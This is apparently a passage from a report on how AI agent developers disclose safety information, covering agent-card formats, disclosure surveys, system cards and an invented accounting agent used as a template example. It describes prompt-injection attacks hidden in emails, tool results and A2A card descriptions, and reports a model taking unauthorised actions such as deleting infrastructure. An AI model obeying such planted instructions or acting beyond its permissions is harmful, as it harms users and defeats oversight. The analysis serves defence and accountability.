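Each paper also received an overall score, a weighted average in which an item counts 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing. Architecture and evaluation are weighted 25% each, data origins and governance 20% each, and benchmark design 10%. A paper could therefore omit governance and safety and still score 80 out of 100. Li and Tao say that the score measures reporting and does not show whether an agent is good or ready for use.

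### What practitioners want on the card

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies and drew on a survey of 370 executives. The interviewees wanted a first look at an agent to show its owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, abilities, autonomy level, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. They also asked for "evidence of least privilege", meaning proof that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs.

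One of them, who works in healthcare, explained why this last item matters. Company agents often run with the access rights of whoever created them. If someone with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague without that access, the colleague can see the records through the agent. A plain list of permissions might not reveal the problem, because the person who built the agent would be entitled to every permission on it.

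The interviewees did not think a card would be enough. Before anything else, they wanted a complete inventory of the company's agents, because some companies have thousands that nobody monitors. They also wanted records of what each agent did. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails.

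Elsayed and Jones propose that governance software fill in the card automatically from the agent's own platform and keep it up to date. Both work at Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal. It is still a good approach for agents whose tools change every few weeks. It would work best inside a company that controls its own agents, and it would not require vendors to publish the card.

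### The A2A agent card is a connection file

The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different developers find each other and hand over work. Its central file is also called an agent card, which can cause confusion. For example, a travel-booking agent that needs a hotel room fetches the A2A agent card from a standard location on the hotel company's server, reads the name, description and abilities of the hotel's agent, and sends its request to the address in the file.

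The agent card has 14 fields in version 1.0.0 of the protocol, containing the information another program needs to connect. One field names the organisation behind the agent. Another, "securitySchemes", specifies only how a caller must log in, though its name sounds like safety information. It does not cover, for example, what a hotel's agent may do with a guest's passport number.

A company can sign its A2A agent card, which proves where the file came from and that nobody has altered it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature does not make the claims in the file true or safe. The other agent's model also reads the card's description, so a dishonest publisher could try to hide a prompt injection in it.

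Tsoi (2026) proposed a separate connection file in *AgentCard*, with nearly the same name as the A2A agent card. The proposal was an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and expired in October. It requires a card to be rejected if the stated energy use of a request is above zero but below the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information, yet it has no field for safety tests. Tsoi warns readers not to trust an agent solely because of its declared abilities, and the same warning applies to the A2A card.

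### The formats side by side

In the table, "yes" means the format has a heading, field or question for the item. "Part" means it has a broader or related one that could bring out some of the answer, and "no" means it has neither. "Update rule" refers to a rule for revising the document when the product changes. The table omits safety cases and laboratories' system cards because they have no fixed headings.

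| Format | Tools | Permissions | Autonomy | Memory | Confirmations | Injection tests | Third-party tests | Incidents | Responsible party | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part |
| FactSheet | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| System card (2022 proposal) | No | No | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part | No | Part | Part |
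| EvalCard | No | No | No | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part |
| Audit card | No | No | No | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Part | Yes |
| AI Agent Index | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Policy Card | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Exgentic agent card | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| AGENT-O agent card | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
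| A2A agent card | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part |

The Index comes closest to describing an agent fully, and developers could fill in its fields far better than outsiders can. The Policy Card is strongest on permissions, which the Index covers least well.

### What no format covers

None of these formats has a separate heading for prompt injection. Several have a general heading for safety or attacks, which a developer could fill with a test of the model, or of something else, without leaving a visible gap.

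The formats also fail to connect test results with permissions. Policy Cards list permissions but not test results, and EvalCards do the reverse. Audit cards come closer because auditors must state whether they tested the scaffold, but the cards record the auditors' access to the system rather than the agent's access to, for example, a mailbox. A developer could follow any of these templates and report a low attack success rate without mentioning that the agent's send tool was switched off during the test.

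Confirmations raise a similar problem. The Index records whether an agent asks before it acts, but no format includes how often users notice a bad request when asked to confirm it. An agent's disclosures would therefore look the same whether its users approve everything or read carefully.

None of these formats works well for platforms that let customers build agents. HubSpot's customers decide which actions of a Breeze agent need approval, so HubSpot cannot describe every agent on its platform. A customer could describe its own agent but has probably never tested it for prompt injection. FactSheets let a supplier pass information to the company that sells the product, but have no procedure for settings that the buyer changes afterwards.

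No format adequately covers the tools that other companies add to the servers an agent uses. A supplier must issue a new version of its FactSheet when it changes the service, and a Policy Card has rules for changing the policy, but neither format requires anyone to watch for changes made by others.

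## What do agent developers publish today?

Most developers publish little about the safety of their agents, although many templates are available. The best evidence is the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, which records what companies had made public by 31 December 2025. Only four of the agents had their own system card, and one of those cards contains no safety test results.

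### How the survey worked

The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. To count as an agent, a product had to reach at least L2 on the autonomy scale, make at least three tool calls without help, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied, loosely worded tasks. It also had to be significant, which was usually shown by 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming.

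The last criterion excludes agents built for a single field, so the survey would not cover an agent that only does bookkeeping. The survey includes large suppliers of office and business software, such as Microsoft, Google and SAP. Staufer and colleagues note that embedded agents are easy to undercount because people search for the product rather than the agent inside it.

Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five work mainly by operating a browser or a device. The other 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up agents to automate their work.

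Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total. Each expert handled the same fields for every agent to keep the standards consistent, and a colleague reviewed each entry. The experts disagreed on 37 fields and settled these by discussion. They read public documents and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how any agent behaved.

The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The low response rate is a weakness because a document the researchers missed looks the same in the results as one that does not exist.

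The first Index had a higher response rate. Staufer and colleagues attribute this to its broader criteria, which included agents from academic groups that were keen to reply. The two editions cover different kinds of agent and mostly use different fields, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

### What was missing

Companies describe their agents but leave out most of the safety evidence. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. In the other categories combined, about 8% of entries were empty.

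The published totals differ slightly. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the home page of *The AI Agent Index* now lists 227. The website does not explain the change, but the researchers may have corrected some entries after the press release. The version of the paper with the lower total had 133 empty safety fields. Only two of the 29 additional gaps are in the safety category, so the finding about safety hardly changes.

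Enterprise agents appear to have the highest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, just ahead of browser agents at 63%. The press release and one version of the paper give these two figures the other way round, so the press release ranks browser agents as the worst. The 64% is 67 of 104 fields, which matches eight fields for each of the 13 enterprise agents. The 63% is 25 of 40, which matches the five browser agents. The difference is tiny, but it means that ordinary business software did no better than the browsers that have attracted most of the criticism. Chat agents did better, with 43% empty, probably because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the twelve.

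The table gives the number of agents for which the researchers found each kind of information.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, usually for information security | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
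| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The more directly information concerns a particular agent's behavior, the less of it developers publish. A company can earn a security certificate or adopt a safety framework without testing its agent against attacks. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the indexed agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of those come with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

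Staufer and colleagues see "a weaker form of 'safety washing'" in this pattern, since companies publish reassuring principles but are selective about the evidence. The criticism is fair for the principles. The contrast the researchers draw between capability and safety is less stark when only test results are compared, because most developers publish few measurements of any kind. Only nine agents had published capability benchmarks, and five had published internal safety results.

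The figures for third-party testing are harder to interpret. Staufer and colleagues found no information about it for 23 of the 30 agents and describe it as documented for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four unexplained. ChatGPT Agent is not one of the three, although several cybersecurity organisations attacked it before release, according to its system card. Some companies report that a test took place but withhold the results, and researchers could reasonably count such testing as documented or not.

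A filled field may also contain very little, since the average is 14 words. In the AI Agent Index's entry for *ChatGPT Agent*, for example, the guardrails field contains a mention of training against prompt injection and harmful tasks, a note that memory was off at launch, and a link to the system card. A company that made a similar statement without a system card would also have a filled field. The count of empty fields therefore understates how much a buyer would still need to find out.

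However, an empty field does not prove that a company did nothing. Perplexity had paid for an outside audit of Comet that was not yet public when the survey closed. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal work like this, as well as documents in languages other than English and Chinese. They give the same caution about the five agents from Chinese companies, only one of which had a published safety framework.

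The general picture had apparently not changed by August 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described the agent ecosystem as generally lacking "transparency and standardized safety practices". It cites Staufer and colleagues in the same passage, so it is not fully independent confirmation. It also says that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots, which is a reason to test the agent itself.

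### The ChatGPT agent system card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is the fullest of the four. OpenAI published it on 17 July 2025, the day it launched an agent that can operate a browser, run code in a terminal and read accounts such as Google Drive. Much of the card resembles any other model's documentation, covering hateful and illegal content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), false statements, bias, performance in different languages and the danger that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

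The most useful chapter for an ordinary user covers the product's own risks, which OpenAI divides into prompt injection, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users. The table shows the chapter's main results alongside those for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, running on the o3 model. Higher scores are better throughout.

| What OpenAI tested | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|
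| Ignored planted instructions, text browser, artificial examples | 99.5% | not given |
| Ignored planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Did not go and fetch private data, then leak it | 67% | 75% |
| Asked the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | not given |
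| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | not given |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 98% |
| Refused banned financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | not given |
| Refused tasks that invade someone's privacy | 98.5% | not given |

The new agent did worse than Operator on four of the five tests for which both have a score. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the comparison. It could have reported only the 99.5% score, which comes from artificial examples in a text browser and would have led readers to think the problem was nearly solved.

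The row about fetching private data is closest to the plumber's email with the hidden line, because the agent would have to find the bank statements before forwarding them. In OpenAI's test, the model failed to resist such attacks a third of the time. The testers built these cases from weaknesses they had found while attacking the agent, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often.

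OpenAI's prompt injection results all cover the model alone. The product also has automated monitors that look for attacks, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before it sends anything. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks get past all of these protections, which is the figure a user would most want. It reports separately on whether the agent asks for confirmation, so a reader cannot tell whether an agent misled by a hidden instruction still asks before acting on it.

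OpenAI says the 91.0% score for confirmations understates the true rate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The nearly perfect scores for payments and important messages partly support this. But an office manager may also care about routine messages, such as a promise to pay a plumber on Friday, which might not count as high-stakes.

The card contains less information about plain mistakes. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong product, and says the user can catch the error at the confirmation step. It does not report how often the agent gets a purchase wrong or how often users notice. For accidental leaks of personal data, testers tried eight risky tasks by hand and the agent passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that failed one such task in ten would still pass eight in a row about 43% of the time. OpenAI does not state how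 many cases the percentages in the table are based on.

Some of the protections are limits on the product. If the agent is logged in to an email or bank account in its visual browser, a "watch mode" pauses it whenever the user stops paying attention or leaves the conversation. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not extract data from that memory, and restricted the terminal mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. These details help readers see what a successful attack could reach, but they describe the product at launch, and OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of them. Someone who reads the card in December 2026 would have to check whether they still apply to the current product.

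OpenAI also left out the details of the attacks that outside testers used, to avoid helping later attackers. That is reasonable, but OpenAI could have published the number of attempts and the overall success rate without revealing any methods.

### The other three cards

The count of four depends on what qualifies as an agent's own card. Staufer and colleagues count only two in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere they add the cards for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's entry relies mostly on the model's system card, which may explain the difference. They also found third-party testing for Codex but did not report any for Claude Code.

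Google's document is an even more doubtful case. Google calls it a "System Card" in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, but the document's own title is *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025). It describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that looks at screenshots and proposes mouse clicks and typing. Other companies can build this model into their own products. The model is also missing from the list of 30 agents on the Index's home page, where Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise.

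The card reports capability in detail. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, the model scored 69.0% on the official leaderboard and 65.7% when an outside company, Browserbase, measured it. On another set, WebVoyager, the two figures were 88.9% and 79.9%. Google notes that these scores are sensitive to the agent's surroundings and instructions, and links to a document on its methods.

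Google's card for its screen-control model gives no safety figures. Google relies on the evaluations it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the newer model was further trained to control a screen and can do things the older one was not built for. Google writes that some internal safety results "are listed below", but the text below only describes risks and protections. The risks include prompt injection and irreversible actions, such as clicking the wrong button or filling in the wrong form, but Google doesn't report how often any of them occur. It also exempted the model from its Frontier Safety Framework, a process for assessing severe risks, on the grounds that the model can only control browsers and mobile screens.

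Google's description of confirmations is more informative. Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as making purchases and sending messages, and to ask the user before taking them if the developer's instructions require it. A separate monitoring system can also require confirmation, and Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. A company that builds an email agent on this model would know what it has to do, but its customers would need a document from the company to learn whether it had done so.

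OpenAI and Google therefore count equally among the four, although only one of them published a table of failures. A survey that included success rates against attacks, for instance, would show the difference.

### System cards in 2026

System cards for newer models cover agents in more detail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports on a card that OpenAI updated on 3 August 2026, which covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI attacked them with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks. When GPT-Red posed as the user and tried to override the developer's instructions, it succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses worked far more often, with average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

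Reporting the two kinds of attack separately is useful because an email agent mostly faces the second kind. A company that published only the first figure would make its model look about 75 times as safe. The rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and do not predict how often a real product would leak data. They also cannot be compared with the 2025 scores for ChatGPT agent to measure progress, because OpenAI used different attacks.

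NeuralTrust, which sells AI security, points to other results in the original card of 26 June. Sol took unauthorised actions, such as deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials, more often than the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, and the 2025 card had no comparable measurement.

NeuralTrust also reports that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting prompt injection when it worked through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Google Drive, but 0.910 when it called functions defined by a developer. Many embedded agents call developer-defined functions, so a software company that used the connector score to sell one would be quoting a real result for a different kind of product.

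OpenAI and its competitors have since released newer models. The GPT-5.6 card is still a clear advance on the Gemini 2.5 document because it measures attacks through tools and separates them by route. However, it covers only the model, not any product built on it.

Google leaves some safety choices to developers. Its developer guide for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, *Computer use*, describes safety policies that developers can adjust and a scan of each screenshot for hidden instructions. The scan is opt-in, so two products on the same Gemini model may have different defences. When Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said it had trained the model specifically to resist prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no research or attack results to support this.

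Some useful disclosure appears outside system cards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes, but praises Anthropic for publishing an overview of how it contains Claude in its products. Readers can learn things from such an overview that attack tests do not show, such as which files an agent could reach if an attack succeeded.

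### Office and business software

Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific system card for any of the survey's 13 enterprise platforms, which include agents from Microsoft, Google, SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They found reported security incidents or concerns for Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise. The enterprise developers mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance. For seven of the 13 platforms, the developers describe guardrails that the customer can set up, but document no sandbox or other containment.

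An agent developer may refer buyers to another company's document. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office and IT work, lists the outside models it uses. The entry for its Build Agent names Claude Opus 4.6, gives the exact version and cites Anthropic's system card as the source. ServiceNow adds that the agent uses the model for reasoning, planning, tool calling and writing code, and that it has not retrained the model.

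Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, also publishes model cards, though only for models it has built itself. It has a card for a model that matches first names, for example, but an agent that runs on another company's model would not be covered. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* describes attacks by the company's own testers, checks on harmful content and trials in which employees act out realistic situations.

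Salesforce also has outside firms attack its products, which is known as penetration testing. Salesforce's *External Security Assessments* lists a summary for Agentforce, the company's agent platform, dated 3 November 2026. Salesforce states that documents in this series give the scope of the testing and contain no "details of any vulnerabilities or findings". A customer can learn that somebody tested Agentforce and roughly what they tested, but not how well it did.

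There may be good reasons for this. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, and Salesforce says it tracks and resolves the problems its testers find. But OpenAI published a 67% score for its own agent without explaining how to attack it.

### HubSpot Breeze: certificates in place of test results

HubSpot promises its customers "AI you can understand and verify". It publishes a great deal about its Breeze agents, but hardly any of it concerns how they behave. Testing matters for these agents because background workflows can proceed without approval, even though approval is on by default. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop an agent once it is running.

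HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* includes what the company calls model cards for 14 of its agents. Each card has a short description, a diagram of how data flows through the AI model, and a set of security controls. HubSpot matches the controls to three published frameworks, one from NIST and two from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. HubSpot writes that its Prospecting Agent "researches and executes personalized outreach strategies" for possible customers. HubSpot does not state in the description whether a person approves each message, and the card has no test results.

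A related page, HubSpot's *Content Generation*, names two of the controls: the model's supplier keeps none of the data, and no third party trains its models on customers' data. These are valuable privacy promises, but they don't cover what the agent does with its tools. An agent could send customers the wrong prices without breaking either promise. The page also lists a Content Agent as live, but in place of a description it has what appears to be placeholder text, "Description of the new feature". This suggests that few people inside or outside the company rely on these cards.

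The certificates are much more substantial. HubSpot's *Trust Center* offers a 2026 SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor evaluates the company's controls for security, availability and confidentiality, along with a report on controls relevant to financial reporting and an attestation for health data. The previous year's SOC 2 report explicitly included Breeze. A buyer would learn a lot from these documents about whether HubSpot protects its servers, but little about whether a malicious email could take over an agent, because the agent could obey the email while every server worked as intended.

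The most relevant document concerns a penetration test. Staufer and colleagues report that the firm PacketLabs tested Breeze, and that HubSpot gives no methods or results. According to its Trust Center, however, HubSpot has a summary of a 2025 test by outside experts, which covered its web application and the language models behind its AI features. The summary includes the methods, key findings and fixes. Customers can get the restricted documents after confirming their email address, while anyone else must first accept a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues correctly recorded no published results because they used only public information, but a serious buyer could see more than their survey implies.

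The confidentiality agreement still has drawbacks. A researcher who signed it could not freely compare HubSpot's results with Salesforce's. People who buy from HubSpot's customers might receive the agent's emails, but they have little reason to know that the document exists.

Secondhand accounts partly fill the gap, but their reliability varies. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* states that PacketLabs' test found low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. If true, this would be the most important public fact about Breeze's security. However, Adversa AI sells security services, and its page gives two different overall risk scores for Breeze, 4.01 and 2.93. It also cites the AI Agent Index for the finding, but the paper on the Index reports no results from the test. A buyer could reasonably ask HubSpot about the claim but shouldn't treat it as established.

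Adversa AI also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that Breeze uses, whereas Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze supported only OpenAI's models. HubSpot may have added a model since the survey. Breeze selects its model automatically, so a customer who wanted to read the right system card would first have to ask HubSpot which model was in use.

One outside test, *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* by the software review site G2, measures behaviour. G2 ran HubSpot's customer service agent through 50 tasks four times, and it passed 18.5 on average. An AI judge separately rated its answers at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy. The tasks tested customer service rather than resistance to attacks, and the scores depend on which tasks G2 chose. A shop owner can still learn more from this test about what the agent might say to customers than from any of HubSpot's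 14 cards.

HubSpot is more forthcoming about security incidents. Its Trust Center describes how, in August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift, another company's AI chatbot, to the systems of Drift's customers. HubSpot at first found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. After investigating further, it reported that attackers had reached some customers' data, and it notified those affected. In May 2026, it replaced the credentials for Composio, a company whose toolkits connect apps to HubSpot, after a leak there, and later reported that it had found no harm to its customers. These notices give dates, causes and remedies, but HubSpot has published nothing as specific about how its own agents respond to a malicious email.

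## What should the document say about the agent's powers and who is responsible?

HubSpot's model cards show that a company can fill in a template and still leave a buyer unsure whether a person approves each message. An agent safety document needs fields that make such gaps visible. Half of the document should describe what the agent can do, how people control it and who is responsible for it, and the other half should report test results.

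Public descriptions of agents tend to cover their tools but not how people can check, correct or challenge their actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources on agents, 46 of them research papers, and found that 40 clearly described the tools. Only six made clear where the agent pauses before a consequential action, two explained how anyone could repair a mistake, and one, a general paper on design, explained how an affected person could challenge an action. The sample was not random and one person did the main coding, so the figures cannot show how many products lack these controls, but they are a good guide to what a template must explicitly require.

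### An invented agent

The entries in this section use invented companies and products. They describe Marlpit Clerk, an agent in an accounting package from the software company Marlpit. Clerk reads supplier email, prepares invoices, schedules payments and books travel. It runs on a model from Oriel and a scaffold from Stanchion, a platform for building agents. Ashdown Joinery, a firm with twelve staff, has switched it on.

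| Field | Adequate entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Marlpit Clerk 3.2.0, released by Marlpit Ltd on 9 November 2026. This document covers no other version. | Marlpit Clerk, our latest AI assistant |
| Intended uses | Filing supplier bills, invoicing customers, paying existing suppliers, and booking trains, economy flights and hotels, for firms with up to 50 staff | Helps your business get more done |
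| Excluded uses | Blocked by code: payroll, tax returns, changes to bank details. Advice only: do not connect a mailbox that receives personnel or medical letters. | Please use responsibly |
| Model and scaffold | Oriel 4, snapshot of 2 October 2026, for all customers; Stanchion 7.1. Marlpit has not retrained the model. | Powered by leading AI models |

The version number lets readers match the document to the product they are using, and later to an incident. It has to identify the whole agent, because one product name can cover several combinations of model and scaffold. Staufer and colleagues record in their sample entry that Claude Code can run on any Claude model and that the default depends on the customer's subscription. A company that offers a choice of models should list them all and mark the ones it has tested in the product.

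The entry on excluded uses separates uses that the code blocks from uses that Marlpit only advises against. A buyer can rely on the blocks without training anyone. The advice only works if the person setting up Clerk reads it, so Marlpit should keep it short and repeat it on the screen where customers connect a mailbox.

### Tools, rights and data

The entry "Connects to your email, bank and accounts" is too vague because it leaves out whether the agent can pay a bill or only read it. Marlpit's entry lists four kinds of permission for each tool.

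| Tool | Read | Write | Send | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | One shared mailbox | Labels and drafts; cannot delete | Replies to suppliers already in the ledger | No |
| Accounts ledger | Everything except payroll | Bills and draft invoices; cannot edit bank details | Invoices to existing customers | No |
| Bank connection | Balance and scheduled payments | No | No | Suppliers already in the ledger |
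| Travel site | Prices and past bookings | Dates and travellers' names | Booking details to airlines and hotels | One company card |

The restriction on bank details may be the most important fact in this table. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that changes suppliers' bank details while tidying up data, and a finance system that approves the changes automatically. That agent needed only the right to edit a record to redirect money. Readers can miss such combinations in a list of tools, so Marlpit should add a sentence on what the rights allow together. Clerk cannot pay a stranger, because a person has to enter each new supplier's bank details, but it could pay a genuine supplier twice.

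Marlpit also has to explain how Clerk logs in. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often give an agent their own password, or a long-lived key that works for anyone who holds it, so nobody can show afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. An entry such as "secure authentication" would be too vague. An adequate entry would be: "Clerk has a separate login for each tool. Each login expires after an hour, and the customer can cancel it sooner. Clerk never holds a staff password."

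The data field shows what an attacker could steal and which outside companies receive copies. Marlpit might write: "Clerk sends the text of every email and attachment it reads to Oriel, which deletes it after 30 days and does not train on it. Clerk keeps notes on each supplier, such as the usual payment terms, until a user deletes them. Users can read and correct the notes." The field should cover these notes separately because attackers can plant text in an agent's memory.

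### What the agent does without asking

The document should list autonomy, confirmations, limits and undo for each task in one table. Shi and DiFranzo argue that describing each class of action is more useful than giving an agent one autonomy level, since the same agent may take both trivial and consequential actions. The levels below follow the scale by Feng and colleagues, from L1 (the user directs each step) to L5 (the user only observes).

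| Task | Level | Default confirmation | Limit | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a supplier's bill | L5 | None | 300 emails a day | In the ledger, for 90 days |
| Reply to a supplier | L4 | Every reply | 50 a day | None |
| Send a customer invoice | L4 | Every invoice | 40 a day | Credit note; nobody can recall the email |
| Pay an existing supplier | L4 | Payments over £250 | £1,000 a day without approval | Until 5 pm the day before payment |
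| Book travel | L3 | Every booking | £600 a trip | Depends on the fare |

A company that wrote only "humans stay in control" would leave the whole table blank.

The entry on confirmations should also describe what the user sees. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a question like "shall I proceed?" may be too vague for a travel booking. They want the user to see the exact itinerary, final price, travellers affected and any restrictions before buying. Marlpit could include a picture of Clerk's confirmation box.

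More confirmations do not necessarily make an agent safer. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It would therefore help if Marlpit reported how many confirmation requests a typical customer gets, since a manager can read twelve a week with some care but probably not two hundred.

Spending limits let a customer work out the worst case. With a cap of £1,000 a day, Clerk could misspend at most £3,000 without approval over a three-day weekend. If Marlpit had set only the £250 threshold, Clerk could make 40 payments of £250 in one day, £10,000 in total, without approval. A limit on each action therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Marlpit should also state what enforces each limit, since a cap in the bank's own system is harder for the agent to exceed than one in its instructions.

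Some of these remedies only partly undo the action. A credit note corrects the customer's account, but the customer has still received a wrong invoice. Shi and DiFranzo separate irreversible effects from those that someone can reverse, pause or compensate for, and they do not count retrying the task as recovery. Where nothing can repair an action, they recommend saying so and strengthening the check beforehand. This is why Clerk asks before every reply, including harmless ones.

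The document should have a separate field for how to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that some enterprise platforms give customers only two ways to do this: stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A governance specialist interviewed by Elsayed and Jones asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Marlpit's entry might be: "Any user can stop Clerk from the home screen. It starts no new action after ten seconds. Payments already with the bank will go ahead unless you cancel them there." The usual wording, "you can switch it off at any time", omits the pending payments.

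### Records, identification and redress

The remaining fields matter most after something has gone wrong, often to people who never chose to use the agent.

| Field | Adequate entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Each action has a reference number, linked to the email that prompted it, the rule that allowed it, the result and any approval. The customer's administrator can export the log. Marlpit keeps it for 13 months. | Full audit trail |
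| How Clerk identifies itself | In emails: a line naming Clerk and the firm using it. To the travel site: signed requests. To the bank: its own login. To hotels: not at all. | We believe in transparent AI |
| Known failures and incidents | Before 3.2.0, Clerk paid 31 bills twice after suppliers resent them under new numbers. It still misreads some bills that list two currencies. Marlpit knows of no successful prompt injection, from customer reports and a monthly review of logs. | AI can make mistakes |
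| Contact and redress | Suppliers and customers: the firm named in the email, quoting the reference number. Users: Marlpit's safety desk, which replies within two working days. A person reviews every complaint. | Contact support |

**Logs.** *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list of what to record, including inputs, policy conditions, resulting actions, and any human approval or override. A bare list of tool calls is much less useful because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, it may show that a message went out but not which request authorised the recipient. But a complete log exposes suppliers' letters and a detailed record of what each employee approved, so the entry has to state who can read the log and for how long.

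The document describes the log but cannot replace it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises model cards and system cards as static summaries of one release. To reconstruct a failure at a particular customer, an investigator also needs to know who changed which setting, on which model version and with whose approval.

**Identification.** Staufer and colleagues found that seven of their 30 agents published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. An agent may also be identifiable to one audience but not to another, so Marlpit needs an entry for each audience.

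Organisations that deal with an agent would also want to know who runs it, who asked it to act and what that person allowed. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) expects many agents to work inside a customer's own browser or app, where the organisation may be unable to tell them from the customer. A published document can state who runs the agent, but the other answers differ with every request. Clerk would therefore have to supply them itself, for instance with proof that Ashdown had authorised a hotel booking of up to £600.

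Marlpit could not cite a standard here, because engineers have not settled on one. In February, NIST was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) which details an agent's identity should include and whether they should be fixed or depend on the task. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the problem came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a recent meeting on internet standards. Flanagan also asks what identification reveals about the people behind an agent, so Marlpit should state what each signed request discloses about the customer, such as the name of the firm or the employee.

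**Failures.** In the sample entry for Claude Code, the incidents field lists only an espionage campaign orchestrated with AI. That is serious, but it involves people misusing the product, so an ordinary customer would learn nothing from it about mistakes or attacks on users. Separate lines for mistakes, attacks and misuse would solve this. "None known" is a reasonable entry only if the company explains how it looks for problems.

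**Redress.** A supplier whom Clerk has underpaid has no Marlpit account and cannot see the log. Shi and DiFranzo argue that such people need to be able to identify the action and have someone review it, even though they cannot access the agent's own screens. A reference number at the foot of each email would be an easy way to do this. The firm using Clerk should handle the complaint first, since it owes the money, and Marlpit should have to help it find the cause.

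### Which company can supply each field

No single company can truthfully complete the whole document. The table shows what each of the four can vouch for.

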